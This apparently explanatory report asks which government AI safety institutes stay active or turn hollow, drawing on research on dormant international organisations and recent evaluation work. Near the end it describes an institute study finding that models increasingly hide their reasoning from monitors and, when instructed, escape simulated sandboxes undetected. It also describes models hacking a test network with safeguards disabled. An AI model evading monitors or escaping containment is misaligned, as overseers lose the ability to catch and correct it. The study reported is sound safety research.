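# Predicting whether AI safety institutes stay active or become hollow

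## What are AI safety institutes, and what would make one hollow?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. Britain founded the first in November 2023. About ten governments now have one or belong to the international network of these institutes.

Some AI safety institutes run demanding tests on the newest AI models. Others mostly hold meetings and issue statements, and some have gone quiet. Political scientists have seen the same pattern in international organisations, many of which survive for decades while producing very little. Researchers have tried to work out what separates the active organisations from the rest, and their findings might help predict which AI safety institutes will still be doing real work in a few years. The findings may not apply, though, because an AI testing lab is quite different from an international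 organisation such as a customs union.

### What the institutes do

The British institute grew out of a temporary body called the Frontier AI Taskforce. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government gave it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. Its three jobs were to evaluate advanced AI systems, do basic safety research, and pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public.

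An evaluation is a thorough test of a safety-related property of an AI system. The government planned to start with four areas: whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or acquire a weapon; its effects on society, such as manipulation and bias; how easily an attacker could break its safeguards; and abilities that might let it escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself.

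On 8 June 2026, the AI Security Institute, as the British institute is now called, announced a test called RealityTest. It measures whether an AI system discloses what it is when a person asks. The institute modelled the test on the ways real users probe for this, in five languages, in both text and speech. It made the announcement on its public blog, so developers, other governments and ordinary readers could all learn of the test at the same time.

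The institute chooses to be this open. Its founding document allows it to share findings with policymakers, regulators, companies, foreign partners and the public "as appropriate", which gives it wide discretion. It may never publish a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, and most people would probably not want it to.

Governments wanted their own testers for several reasons. Most evaluations of the best AI systems took place inside the companies that built them, and nobody outside could verify the results. The companies also followed no common standard of quality. The UK government argued that officials could not write sensible policy for a technology they did not understand. Some tests also require secret knowledge. To judge whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice about weapons, a tester has to know what accurate advice would look like, and governments guard that information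 closely, which makes this the hardest of these problems for a private testing firm to solve.

One of the AI Security Institute's cyber results is something a ministry might pay to know. The institute compared the hacking skills of "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run, with those of "closed" models, which companies keep on their own computers and can monitor as people use them. It found that recent open models perform about as well as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months. The gap is roughly how much warning a government has between a worrying ability appearing in a closed model and that ability becoming free to download.

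ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, draws a useful comparison with car safety. The American road safety agency crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and then sets national standards. The British institute also runs tests and often publishes them, but it is not a regulator. It does not certify any system as safe, and it takes no responsibility for a company's decision to release one.

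### How the institutes began, and how they lost the word "safety"

- 2 November 2023: The UK government publishes its plan for the institute during the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The prime minister had announced the institute a week earlier, on 26 October, as the minister responsible recounts in a letter to Parliament, Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*. Three months later the AI Safety Institute (2024) has two dozen researchers.
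- 21 May 2024: At a summit in Seoul, leaders of ten countries and the European Union agree to the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). It records a "shared ambition to develop an international network".
- November 2024: The Network holds its first meeting, in San Francisco, with the US Departments of Commerce and State as hosts.
- February 2025: The British body becomes the AI Security Institute.
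- June 2025: Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, re-establishes the US AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- December 2025: The Network becomes the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain becomes its coordinator, as the government announced in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.
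- By October 2026: The US centre has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). An executive order by President Trump had renamed AI "super intelligence" across the government; Dinner (2026), in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, described NASA's rush to comply.

All three bodies have dropped "safety" from their names, but a new name is weak evidence of whether a body is active or hollow. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), the political scientist Julia Gray found that failing organisations often rename themselves in the hope of a fresh start. Her examples include Central Asian economic cooperation, which went through five such transformations in about twenty years. But active bodies change their names too. When Lutnick announced the US centre's new name in 2025, FedScoop reported that its main role looked more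 or less the same. The British institute now has over 100 technical staff, several times what it had under its old name.

### National agencies and one loose network

An international organisation (IO) is a standing body that several states create together, normally with regular meetings and a secretariat, the permanent staff and office that do the daily work. Gray's 2018 study covers organisations that at some point had a permanent office, an annual budget and permanent employees.

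AI safety institutes are not IOs. They are national agencies. The British one is part of the UK government, and the American one sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. One government pays for each of them, and that government can expand it, rename it or gag it without asking anybody else. (The European Union's member of the Network is a partial exception, since the Union is itself a body of many states.)

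Only the Network resembles an international organization, and only loosely. The Seoul statement provides for no secretariat or budget, and it is not binding, using verbs such as "intend", "affirm" and "look forward". The Network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is a member although it was not a party to the Seoul statement, which Germany and Italy joined without becoming members of the Network.

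The research on international organisations doesn't fit either the institutes or the Network neatly. Gray thought that similar reasoning could apply to domestic organisations, which is some reason to try it on the institutes. But Gray warned that researchers would need different criteria for agreements without a secretariat. The Network has no secretariat, but that doesn't prove it is weak, because a cooperative body can do well with hardly any staff when states only need to coordinate and have no hard bargain to strike or enforce. Agreeing on how to measure an AI model may be that kind of problem.

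### Surviving, being active and being effective

Survival, activity and effectiveness are easy to confuse. An organisation survives if it still exists. It is active, or has what researchers call vitality, if it meets regularly and produces the kind of work its mandate promises. It is effective if that work changes something in the world.

Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found in *Death of international organizations* that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 have died. Most still exist, but that alone doesn't show that they are active. The Arab Maghreb Union, an economic pact that North African states founded in 1988, held its last regular meetings in 1994, when Libya refused to take over the presidency. An attempt to revive it in 2001 collapsed because the Moroccan foreign minister stayed away, and its members did not meet in full again until 2012. Yet a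 standard dataset of international organisations records the union as existing year after year, just as it would record an active one.

An organisation can also be very active while its output has little impact, as Gray (2026) pointed out in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*. An AI safety institute could test every major model and still change nothing if companies ignored the findings and ministers never read them. It would be effective if a company fixed a weakness because of a test, or if a ministry prepared for a threat it would otherwise have missed. Outsiders can rarely see either happen. The British institute doesn't decide whether models are released, so outsiders have no list of rulings to check. Activity is much easier to observe, and a forecast about it can be clearly right or wrong.

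### Three ways of being hollow

A hollow organisation still exists, and may still meet, but does little of the work in its mandate. Gray calls such an international organisation a "zombie". For AI safety institutes, it helps to separate three conditions, because they look different from outside and probably have different causes.

A dormant body has stopped meeting, as the Maghreb union had for most of two decades. Dormancy can be useful because, as Gray noted, an organisation maintained at low cost keeps its legal authority and institutional memory, so governments can revive it when politics changes. This helps a testing institute less than a trade pact, because a treaty stays usable while tests of AI models go out of date quickly and the people who know how to run them find other jobs.

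A ceremonial body holds meetings and issues statements but runs no tests. It can look healthy from outside, and it can also recover. The United States set up the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation in 1948 to coordinate Marshall Plan aid. When the aid wound down in the 1950s, the members kept meeting but produced less and less, and their talks on a free trade area failed. In 1961 they turned the organisation into the OECD, which took up economic policy, data collection and reviews of individual countries. An observer in 1958 could not have known whether the meetings would lead to anything new.

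A silenced body may still be testing, but nobody outside can see the results. The US centre comes closest to this. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. By November, ABC News was carrying an Associated Press report that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. The government also declined to hand over key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement it had reached with a nonprofit after a lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

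The centre may still be testing AI systems. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described it as having a role in testing frontier systems before deployment. Some of the centre's work is also still public. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on the centre's draft guidance about measuring how much help an AI system gives its users.

Whether a silenced institute counts as hollow depends on what it promised. The British founding document refers to "publicly accountable evaluations", so a British institute that published nothing would be breaking its promise. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists six functions for the American centre, and none of them commits it to publishing what it finds about a model. The centre could therefore be doing its job in secret, if its results reach the officials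 who need them. But the public couldn't tell whether it was succeeding or failing, and anyone who measures activity by counting publications would score it as dormant in either case.

### Why an empty structure can last

A government might keep paying for an institute that tests nothing. The classic explanation comes from two sociologists, Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They distinguished an organisation's formal structure (its departments, job titles, programmes and stated goals) from what its people do all day. They argued that many organisations adopt formal structures because society has come to expect them, rather than because the structures help to coordinate the work, as the usual theory held.

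Meyer and Rowan argued that people come to believe any responsible organisation has certain parts, such as a personnel office or a safety department. They called these beliefs "myths" because people take the value of the parts for granted, whether or not they work. Having the expected parts makes an organisation look legitimate rather than negligent, which brings it money and trust and improves its chances of survival. But the parts often get in the way of the work, so managers let the work proceed separately from them and avoid inspecting too closely. Sociologists call this separation decoupling. An everyday example from the paper is No Smoking signs, which protect a building's owner from a charge of negligence "regardless of their enforcement".

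An organization is most at risk of becoming hollow when its output is hard to judge. Meyer and Rowan named schools, research units and government bureaucracies as places where nobody can easily appraise the output, and an AI safety institute is both a research unit and a government bureaucracy. After 2023, responsible governments were also increasingly expected to have one. Most institutes did not yet have much testing to show when the Seoul statement praised governments for creating them.

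This explains how a ceremonial institute could last for years. It is less useful for predicting which institutes will become ceremonial, because outsiders struggle to judge the work of all of them, and some test a great deal anyway. In the American case, however, the gap between label and work may have protected the work. By 2025 the word "safety" had become a liability in Washington, so the expected label changed, and roughly the same work continued under the new one for a while.

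### Four candidate predictors

Some other factor must separate the active institutes from the hollow ones, and research on international organisations suggests four, of which staffing is the most obvious. Gray argued that an organisation stays alive if it can compete with its rivals to attract talented people. The US centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and AI companies are trying to hire the same people.

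The other half of Gray's explanation is autonomy, the freedom to act without asking permission. The American centre is a current test case. Reuters, citing The Information, reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Critics told the Associated Press that this could let politics influence the centre's findings, while others thought being closer to the president might bring it more prominence and money.

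A broad mandate could help an institute stay active or make it more likely to become hollow. Britain's institute began with a broad list of risks, from bias to loss of human control. The US centre concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. A narrow mandate is easier to complete and for outsiders to check, but a broad one leaves an institute with more to do if part of its work falls out of favour.

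The last factor that may matter is how an institution was founded. Gray argued that the choices states make when they found an organisation, even where they put the secretariat, can affect how it functions in the long run. If so, it matters a good deal that the British institute began with a team already in place and that the Network began with a statement of intent.

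## How do researchers tell an active international organisation from a hollow one?

Researchers must decide which organisations are active before they can test what keeps them active. This is hard because most datasets record only whether an organisation exists. In 2018 Gray tried to identify the active ones within one family of organisations, and her findings about staffing and autonomy all depend on that classification. Her method has some odd features that could easily mislead a forecaster.

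### Gray's 2018 measure, step by step

Gray began with the Correlates of War list, a standard catalogue of international organisations, and kept only those that aimed to create a free-trade area among their members. That left seventy, counting renamed versions of the same scheme separately. They range from the European Union to the Mano River Union of Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea. The data cover 1948 to 2013, and the average organisation lasted nineteen years.

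She chose trade bodies because they all have roughly the same goal. Comparing the output of a court with that of a peacekeeping force is hard, but all seventy of these organisations had promised freer trade, so a researcher can judge them by the same standard.

Gray gave every organisation a separate code for each year, using two pieces of information. For activity, she looked it up in the Yearbook of International Organizations, a reference work that lists such bodies and their meetings, and supplemented this with reports in Keesing's World Affairs. For output, she compared the trade among the members with the trade that a standard economic model predicts. The rules are short:

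- **Dead:** the Yearbook leaves the organisation out that year or classes it as inactive. Trade makes no difference.
- **Zombie:** the Yearbook lists the organisation or records meetings, but its members trade less than the model predicts.
- **Alive:** the organisation held at least one meeting, and its members trade as much as the model predicts or more.

(A small table in the article contradicts these rules in one cell, where bodies with strong trade and hardly any meetings come out alive. The written rules are the better guide.)

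The economic model is the gravity model of trade, which borrows its shape from Newton. Big economies trade a lot with each other, and distance reduces trade. In its simplest form:

predicted trade = G × (GDP of country A × GDP of country B) ÷ distance between them

G is a constant that economists estimate from real trade figures. They take logarithms, which turns the formula into a sum, and then use a regression to estimate how much each factor matters. Gray's version includes both countries' GDP, the distance between their capitals, and whether they share a border, a language or a colonial past. The model is crude but works surprisingly well. UNCTAD's *A Practical Guide to Trade Policy Analysis* credits it with "extraordinary stability" and the power to explain trade between pairs of countries.

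Gray deliberately left trade agreements out of the model, so it predicts how much two countries should trade given their economies and geography, even without an agreement. If they trade less than that, something is getting in the way, and it may well be politics. She then added up the results for the pairs of countries within each organisation to give it one score per year.

### Coding an invented organisation

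Suppose three countries form a Lakes Union. Arden has a GDP of $100 billion, Borland $50 billion and Corvia $20 billion, and for simplicity none of the economies grows. Borland lies 500 km from each of the others, and Arden and Corvia are 1,000 km apart. With G set at 0.2, the model predicts trade of 0.2 × 100 × 50 ÷ 500 = $2.0 billion a year between Arden and Borland. The same formula gives $0.4 billion for each of the other two pairs, so the predicted total for the union is $2.8 billion a year.

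| Year | Yearbook entry | Actual trade | Actual minus predicted | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (founding) | One meeting | $2.0bn | −$0.8bn | Alive |
| 2 | Two meetings | $2.4bn | −$0.4bn | Zombie |
| 3 | Two meetings | $3.0bn | +$0.2bn | Alive |
| 4 | Inactive | $3.0bn | +$0.2bn | Dead |

In year 1 the union is coded "alive" even though trade is at its weakest, because a special rule applies to founding years. In year 2 the members meet twice but trade too little, so the union is coded "zombie". In year 3 a new copper mine in Arden starts selling to Borland, and the union is coded "alive" again, although its secretariat has done nothing new. In year 4 the governments stop meeting, so the union is coded "dead" even though trade is as strong as ever.

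### What the percentages are percentages of

Gray found that around 52 per cent of organisation-years in the sample were alive, nearly 38 per cent were zombie and around 10 per cent were dead. An organisation-year is one organisation observed for one year, so the 38 per cent figure is not the chance that a new organisation will end up hollow. The Lakes Union would contribute two alive years, one zombie year and one dead year.

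The difference can be large. Imagine ten organisations that each stay active for twelve years and then spend eight years as zombies. Sixty per cent of their organisation-years are alive, yet every one of them ended up hollow. Real organisations also move in both directions. The Mano River Union went from dead to zombie in 1992, when it began to meet more often while its members still traded little. The Arab Maghreb Union went from zombie in 1994 to alive in 2013, after its members finally met again. (Gray's rule for comebacks seems looser than her main rule, since she lets a body return to life if either its meetings or its trade picks up.)

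Gray's headline shares give the probability that a randomly chosen organisation is in each state in a randomly chosen year. A forecaster usually wants to know how many of the bodies founded this year will be hollow in five years, which the shares don't show. Working that out would mean following each organisation forward from its founding, which somebody could do using the lifespans and codes in Gray's appendix.

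Gray makes this worse by coding every organisation as alive in its first year, whatever its members trade. Organisations last nineteen years on average, so founding years are only about 5 per cent of the total and this rule barely changes the overall shares. It matters much more for young bodies. The Arab Maghreb Union went dormant four months after its founding, because of an uprising in Algeria, but is still coded as alive for its first year. The British AI safety institute is only three years old. If someone used Gray's data to work out how often bodies are active in their first three years, a third of the data would be assumed rather than observed.

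### How far to trust the scores

Gray compared her codes with three older scores for regional trade bodies. One came from an expert survey she had co-written, which covered about fifty agreements. Another measured how much integration nineteen agreements had achieved up to 2000. The third rated how fully organisations had implemented their plans, in five-year steps. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistent scores are with one another, was 0.83 for the combination.

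Alpha measures how closely a set of scores move together. It is close to 0 when they are unrelated and reaches 1 when they agree perfectly, and researchers usually regard 0.8 as good. But it also rises with the number of scores. For k scores on a common scale with an average correlation of r:

alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With four scores, an alpha of 0.83 implies an average correlation of about 0.55. That is respectable agreement, though a fair number of organisations must still rank differently from one score to the next. The older scores also track how well economic integration was going, so if all four leave out the quieter work of a secretariat, they will be wrong even though they agree.

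That worry seems justified, because a secretariat's work affects trade only indirectly. Officials can clarify customs rules and press governments that break their promises, but firms decide whether to export. Gray cites research showing that firms in Asia use only 24 per cent of the region's free-trade agreements. Members also belong to several agreements at once, so nobody can tell which one caused a rise in trade. Scoring an AI safety institute the same way would mean judging it by how safe AI models turn out to be, which depends mostly on the companies that build them.

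A trade score can also miss organisations that have become active in other areas. The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), founded in 1975 to integrate the region's economies, made little progress on trade. In 1990 it turned to security and intervened in Liberia's civil war, and it now has what many regard as the most effective peacekeeping system in Africa. A trade score could easily classify it as a zombie. To address this problem, Gray reran her models with a variable meant to capture productive work outside an organisation's original mission, and she reports that the results barely changed.

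In an ordinary regression, the errors cancel out across all the pairs of countries in the data, so some pairs must trade less than predicted, however good their secretariats are. "Alive" therefore means something like "trading at least as much as is normal for countries like these". If every trade bloc improved together, much of the improvement would show up as higher predicted trade, and many blocs would still count as zombies.

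It is also safer to ignore the stars in Gray's regression tables, because the legend that explains them is probably wrong. Stars mark how unlikely an estimate would be if there were no real relationship, and the legend gives one star for a probability below 0.10, two for 0.05 and three for 0.01. In one model, the estimate linking an unattractive headquarters city with zombie status is 1.671, with a standard error (the usual measure of uncertainty) of 0.64. The estimate is 2.6 times its standard error, which corresponds to a probability just under 0.01 and should earn three stars, but the table prints two. The stars in both tables fit a stricter and more common scale of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001, so the findings are probably somewhat stronger than the legend implies. Readers can instead divide each estimate by its standard error. A ratio of about 2 or more, in either direction, is statistically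 significant at the conventional 5 per cent level.

Those tables also show that Gray's model fits active organisations better than hollow ones, which is less encouraging for forecasters. Its pseudo-R², a rough measure of fit from 0 to 1, is 0.40 for being alive, 0.33 for being a zombie and 0.29 for being dead. She thinks this is because researchers have mostly studied what makes organisations work and paid little attention to why they decline.

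### Counting deaths instead

Organisations that have ceased to exist are simpler to count, and researchers can do so for a much larger group. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of international organizations* covers 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005. It includes only those with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets, and it excludes bodies created by other international organisations. By 2015, 218 of the 561 (39 per cent) had ceased to exist.

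The organisations counted as dead ended in several ways. Successors replaced 61, and member states formally dissolved another 58. Forty-eight fell into disuse, defined as more than ten years without any sign of activity. Forty merged with another body or were absorbed by one, and four ended when their founding treaties expired.

The 218 organisations that ended had lasted 23 years on average, and 47 of them lasted less than ten. This average is a poor guide to how long a new organisation will last, because it leaves out the survivors. Of the 24 organisations founded before 1900, eleven were still running in 2015. The chance of surviving falls fairly quickly over the first three decades and levels off at around fifty years.

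Eilstrup-Sangiovanni used a Cox proportional hazards model to see which traits went with survival. The hazard is the rate at which surviving organisations die at a given age. The model assumes that each trait multiplies this rate by a fixed factor, which is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the printed coefficient. European regional bodies died at about seven times the rate of global ones (coefficient 1.975, factor 7.2). Technical and scientific bodies had a death rate 40 per cent below that of economic organisations (coefficient −0.507, factor 0.6). Security bodies died at about 1.8 times the rate of economic ones when she counted only deaths that left no successor.

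Organisations with more members also survived better, but this finding is less certain. It relies on the last recorded number of members, and a failing organisation tends to lose members before it dies, so a small membership may be a symptom of failure rather than a cause.

The First World War offers a rough check on this. Of the forty-seven organisations that existed when it began, sixteen were gone by 1929. Those that disappeared included nine of the twelve European regional bodies and both security bodies, but only two of the nineteen technical ones. The survivors had, on average, twice as many members as the organisations that disappeared. One survivor was the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, founded in 1875, which is probably the closest match on the list to an international network for measuring AI. This is mildly good news for the Network as long as governments keep treating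 AI measurement as a technical matter, but the comparison is less encouraging if they come to see it mainly as a security matter.

A count of deaths can't identify hollow organisations, because it treats them as alive, just like active ones such as the European Union. In Gray's data, zombie years outnumber dead years by almost four to one, so counting only deaths would miss most of the problem. The ten-year rule is also far too slow for AI. An institute that was founded in 2023 and stopped work that year could not count as dead from disuse until 2033. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni accepts that some living organisations are little more than empty shells, but thought that measuring vitality across two centuries would be "a near impossible task".

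Deaths can also mislead in the other direction, because the work often continues elsewhere. In *Governance abhors a vacuum*, Dijkstra, Debre and Heinkelmann-Wild (2023) studied 26 major organisations that had closed. Other institutions fully replaced nine of them and took over parts of another twelve, and only five vanished altogether. Dijkstra and colleagues also found that the leading datasets disagree in about a fifth of cases on whether a closed organisation had a successor. One dataset lists the International Office of Public Hygiene as dead and another as replaced, although the World Health Organization took over its duties under a protocol signed in 1946.

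A member's withdrawal is a weak warning sign that an international organisation will die. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) studied 532 organisations and found that withdrawals don't raise the risk of death on average, although the exit of a founding member does. When an economically powerful member leaves, the organisation seems more likely to survive, perhaps because the shock leads to reforms.

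All of these counts draw on catalogues of organisations that states founded by treaty. The Network rests on a non-binding statement, so the death rates above may not apply to it. In *Analyzing international organizations*, Roger and Rowan (2021) report that informal bodies like the Network make up about 40 per cent of all international organisations. They reran three well-known studies with data they had collected on 260 informal bodies, and some findings held while others changed. In one case, informal organisations appeared to do more than formal ones to improve their members' human rights practices. The lack of a treaty is therefore no reason to assume the Network will be ineffective.

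### Comparing an organisation with its own past

Gray has since moved away from using a single measure. Her *Life, Death, Inertia, Change* (2020) argued for a broader range of outcomes, including change. In August 2026 she turned this idea into a practical scheme in a United Nations University policy brief.

The brief tells the analyst to track two things. Meetings include everything from summits to technical working groups. Activities are whatever the organisation's mandate calls for, such as decisions, reports or monitoring, and Gray says that the analyst should swap in other measures where they suit the body better. For a court, that might be the number of cases it resolves. For an AI safety institute, the obvious choice would be tests of AI models. The analyst then judges whether each is falling, stable or rising against the organisation's own recent record. This avoids having to decide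 how many reports a customs union ought to publish. The two judgements together give one of nine positions:

| | Meetings falling | Meetings stable | Meetings rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Activities falling** | Decline | Stagnation | Stagnation or transition |
| **Activities stable** | Stagnation | Life | Stagnation or transition |
| **Activities rising** | Change | Change | Life (growth) |

As an exception, Gray calls an organisation stagnant rather than alive if its meetings and activities are both flat at a low level. The analyst therefore needs some idea of how much activity counts as low, as well as the direction of change.

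The Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC), the Marshall Plan body that became the OECD, moved through several of these states. Gray places its busy early years in the life state. The late 1950s, when it kept meeting but produced less, count as stagnation. The period after its new mandate in 1961 counts as change, because it began producing new kinds of output while its meetings continued much as before. As that work became routine, the OECD returned to the life state.

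The 2018 method would have scored the organisation on its members' trade, which is almost no guide to the quality of the OECD's country reviews. A count of organisational deaths might well record 1961 as the end of one organisation and the birth of another, since a deep enough change of mandate counts as a succession. The new scheme treats the whole period as the history of one organisation. It also makes sense of the dull years in the middle, when regular meetings gave governments a place to negotiate what the organisation would do next.

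However, Gray chose the example knowing how it ended. The brief gives no figures on how often stagnant bodies recover, so readers can use it to diagnose an organisation's condition but not to estimate the odds of what happens next. It also sets no thresholds, so readers can't tell whether a 10 per cent drop in reports counts as falling or stable, or how many years make up a baseline. Two careful people could therefore code the same organisation differently.

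Deciding what counts as output also takes judgement. Gray describes the World Bank of the 1950s as stagnating, even though it approved loans throughout the decade, because it stuck to a narrow range of infrastructure and energy projects and did little economic analysis. It moved into the change state in the 1960s, when its president, George Woods, made research central to its lending. Gray's reading is reasonable, but someone who only counted loans might have called the bank healthy all along.

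AI safety institutes are also hard to judge because they have little past activity to compare with. A three-year-old institute is still developing, and a single busy year can make the next one look like decline. Gray advises watching ambiguous cases over several periods. That is sensible for a customs union, but an AI safety institute that spends two years in an ambiguous state will have missed several generations of AI models.

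The brief is most useful on what to do once an organisation has stalled. Gray distinguishes a lack of political demand, where governments won't or can't authorise meaningful action, from a lack of capacity, where governments want the work done but the organisation doesn't have the staff or skills to do it. The OEEC's trouble in the late 1950s came mostly from a lack of demand, since more economists in the secretariat would not have settled its members' argument over a free-trade area.

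The two problems often occur together. The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) holds many meetings and issues many plans, but governments send delegates who lack the authority to make commitments on their behalf, and the secretariat has had trouble with staffing. Some of its specialised agencies have clearer mandates and do better than the community as a whole. The smaller Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States, whose members face many of the same economic limits, has built a monetary union and a stronger bureaucracy, and Gray classifies it as alive.

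The distinction applies fairly easily to national institutes. If an institute publishes few tests because it can't hire engineers, a bigger budget might fix the problem within a year or two. But if it has the engineers and its government doesn't want the results published, more money will pay for more unpublished tests. A forecaster has to look at vacancies, budgets and ministers' instructions to tell the two cases apart.

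## Which AI safety institutes are doing evaluation work now?

The British institute is clearly testing AI models now. The American centre probably is too, although it no longer publishes the results. For most of the others, there is too little public evidence to say much either way.

### Five signs to look for

Substantive evaluation work means tests of advanced AI systems that an institute runs or commissions, with results that reach developers, governments or the public. Outsiders can look for five signs of it:

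- **Named models.** The institute, or somebody else in a position to know, says which model it tested. "We evaluated leading systems" doesn't count, because nobody can check it.
- **Tests before release.** The institute had the model before the public did, so its findings arrived while the developer could still act on them.
- **Published methods and results.** The institute gives enough detail for another tester to argue with it, such as how many attempts the model had and whether its safeguards were on.
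- **Tools that others use.** Outside testers run the institute's software or test sets on their own models.
- **A change by a developer.** A company fixes a weakness, adds a safeguard or delays a release because of what the institute found.

The last sign is the most convincing but the hardest to observe, since companies seldom explain why they changed something. OpenAI gave an unusually clear example in September 2025. It said that the US centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day.

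A sensible minimum for calling an institute active is credible evidence that it tested at least one named model in the past twelve months and that the results reached somebody. A shorter window would be unfair to a small institute that manages one or two tests a year, and a longer one would give credit for tests of models that hardly anyone still uses. The other signs show how deep the work goes. Adding up the signs to make a score would be a mistake, because an institute that tests one model thoroughly before release and tells only the developer is doing more than one that publishes a detailed method and never applies it.

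### Breaking into Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of its hardest hacking test so far. The test uses a cyber range, a simulated computer network that an AI model can attack without harming anyone. The model gets some starting access and a set of tools, and the testers record whether it takes over the network, how long it needs and how much the computing costs.

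In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier cyber range, which imitated a small, weakly defended company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder successor with stronger security controls. Its builders did not deliberately include a way in, so a model has to find a route the testers did not plan.

The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The institute then ran three OpenAI models on it:

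| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 runs that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

One GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, who heads the institute, wrote on X: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

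Twelve successes out of twelve is strong evidence, but the sample is small. A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding all twelve times. The bigger problem for the institute is that when every new model solves a range, success rates on it can no longer show which model is stronger. Time and cost can still separate them, as the newer Astra took a little over a third of the older one's time and cost about two fifths as much.

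The conditions also favoured the models. The testers had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI uses to block hacking requests, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more starting access than the testers intended. AISI said the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the released product. Testing without the safeguards is still reasonable, because a government wants to know what happens if somebody gets round them or steals the model.

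Zero Energy shows three of the five signs. The institute named the models, published a technical report, and ran GPT-6.2 Astra on the range between 10 and 13 November, days before OpenAI launched the model. It is less clear whether the test changed anything. The institute said its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, but OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra that rating at launch. The public results cover only one company's models, although the institute expects to test models from others.

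### Measuring whether anyone can watch an AI at work

The next day the institute published a very different kind of study. Companies increasingly use AI models as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. To catch an agent doing something it shouldn't, a company can have a second AI model review the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the notes it writes while working through a problem. An agent is monitorable to the extent that this reviewer can catch it misbehaving.

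In May 2026 the institute published a report predicting that this kind of oversight would erode. Its researchers then measured the relevant properties each time they tested a new model before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of those properties are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a plainer account of the main findings, reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves reviewers less to read. Models have also become better, when a tester asks them to, at controlling what their written reasoning reveals. AISI told models to break out of weak simulated sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, and recent models more often got past a reviewer that could see only their actions.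 Because the testers told the models to escape, the results measure what the models can do but give little indication of how often they would try unprompted.

This study is better evidence of a healthy institute than a single dramatic result would be. The institute tested a written prediction on several models over half a year and published the result even though it was unwelcome. A hollow institute could commission one impressive test from a contractor, but it would struggle to sustain a series like this, which requires a stable team and repeated access to unreleased models.

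### Inspect, the software other testers run

The institute's most widely used product is probably Inspect, a free software framework for testing AI models that it released in May 2024. A test in Inspect has three main parts. The dataset holds the problems and, usually, the right answers. The solver controls how the model works on each problem, which can range from answering one question to working for hours with a web browser and a code editor. The scorer grades the result by comparing it with the right answer or by using another AI model to judge it.

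Because the parts are separate, a tester can change one without changing the others. Suppose an institute in Seoul has 200 cybersecurity problems. It can run all of them on one model, then change a single setting to run the same test on a second model. Inspect also reports how uncertain each score is. If the first model solves 60 per cent of the problems and the second 64 per cent, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the 4-point gap could easily be due to chance.

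Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that several other national institutes already use Inspect, as do independent testers in the United States and elsewhere. They don't name the institutes, so we can't tell from this whether any particular one is active. Software use is also a slow signal, because people could keep using Inspect for years after its developers had left the government.

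Britain's AI Security Institute has also published a study in *Science* of how AI models persuade people, and has compared the hacking skills of open and closed models, naming GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro as the recent open ones. In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations to have Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. Their figure comes from the annual report of the department that runs the institute, which has an incentive to present it favourably, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both described fixing problems that the institute reported to them.

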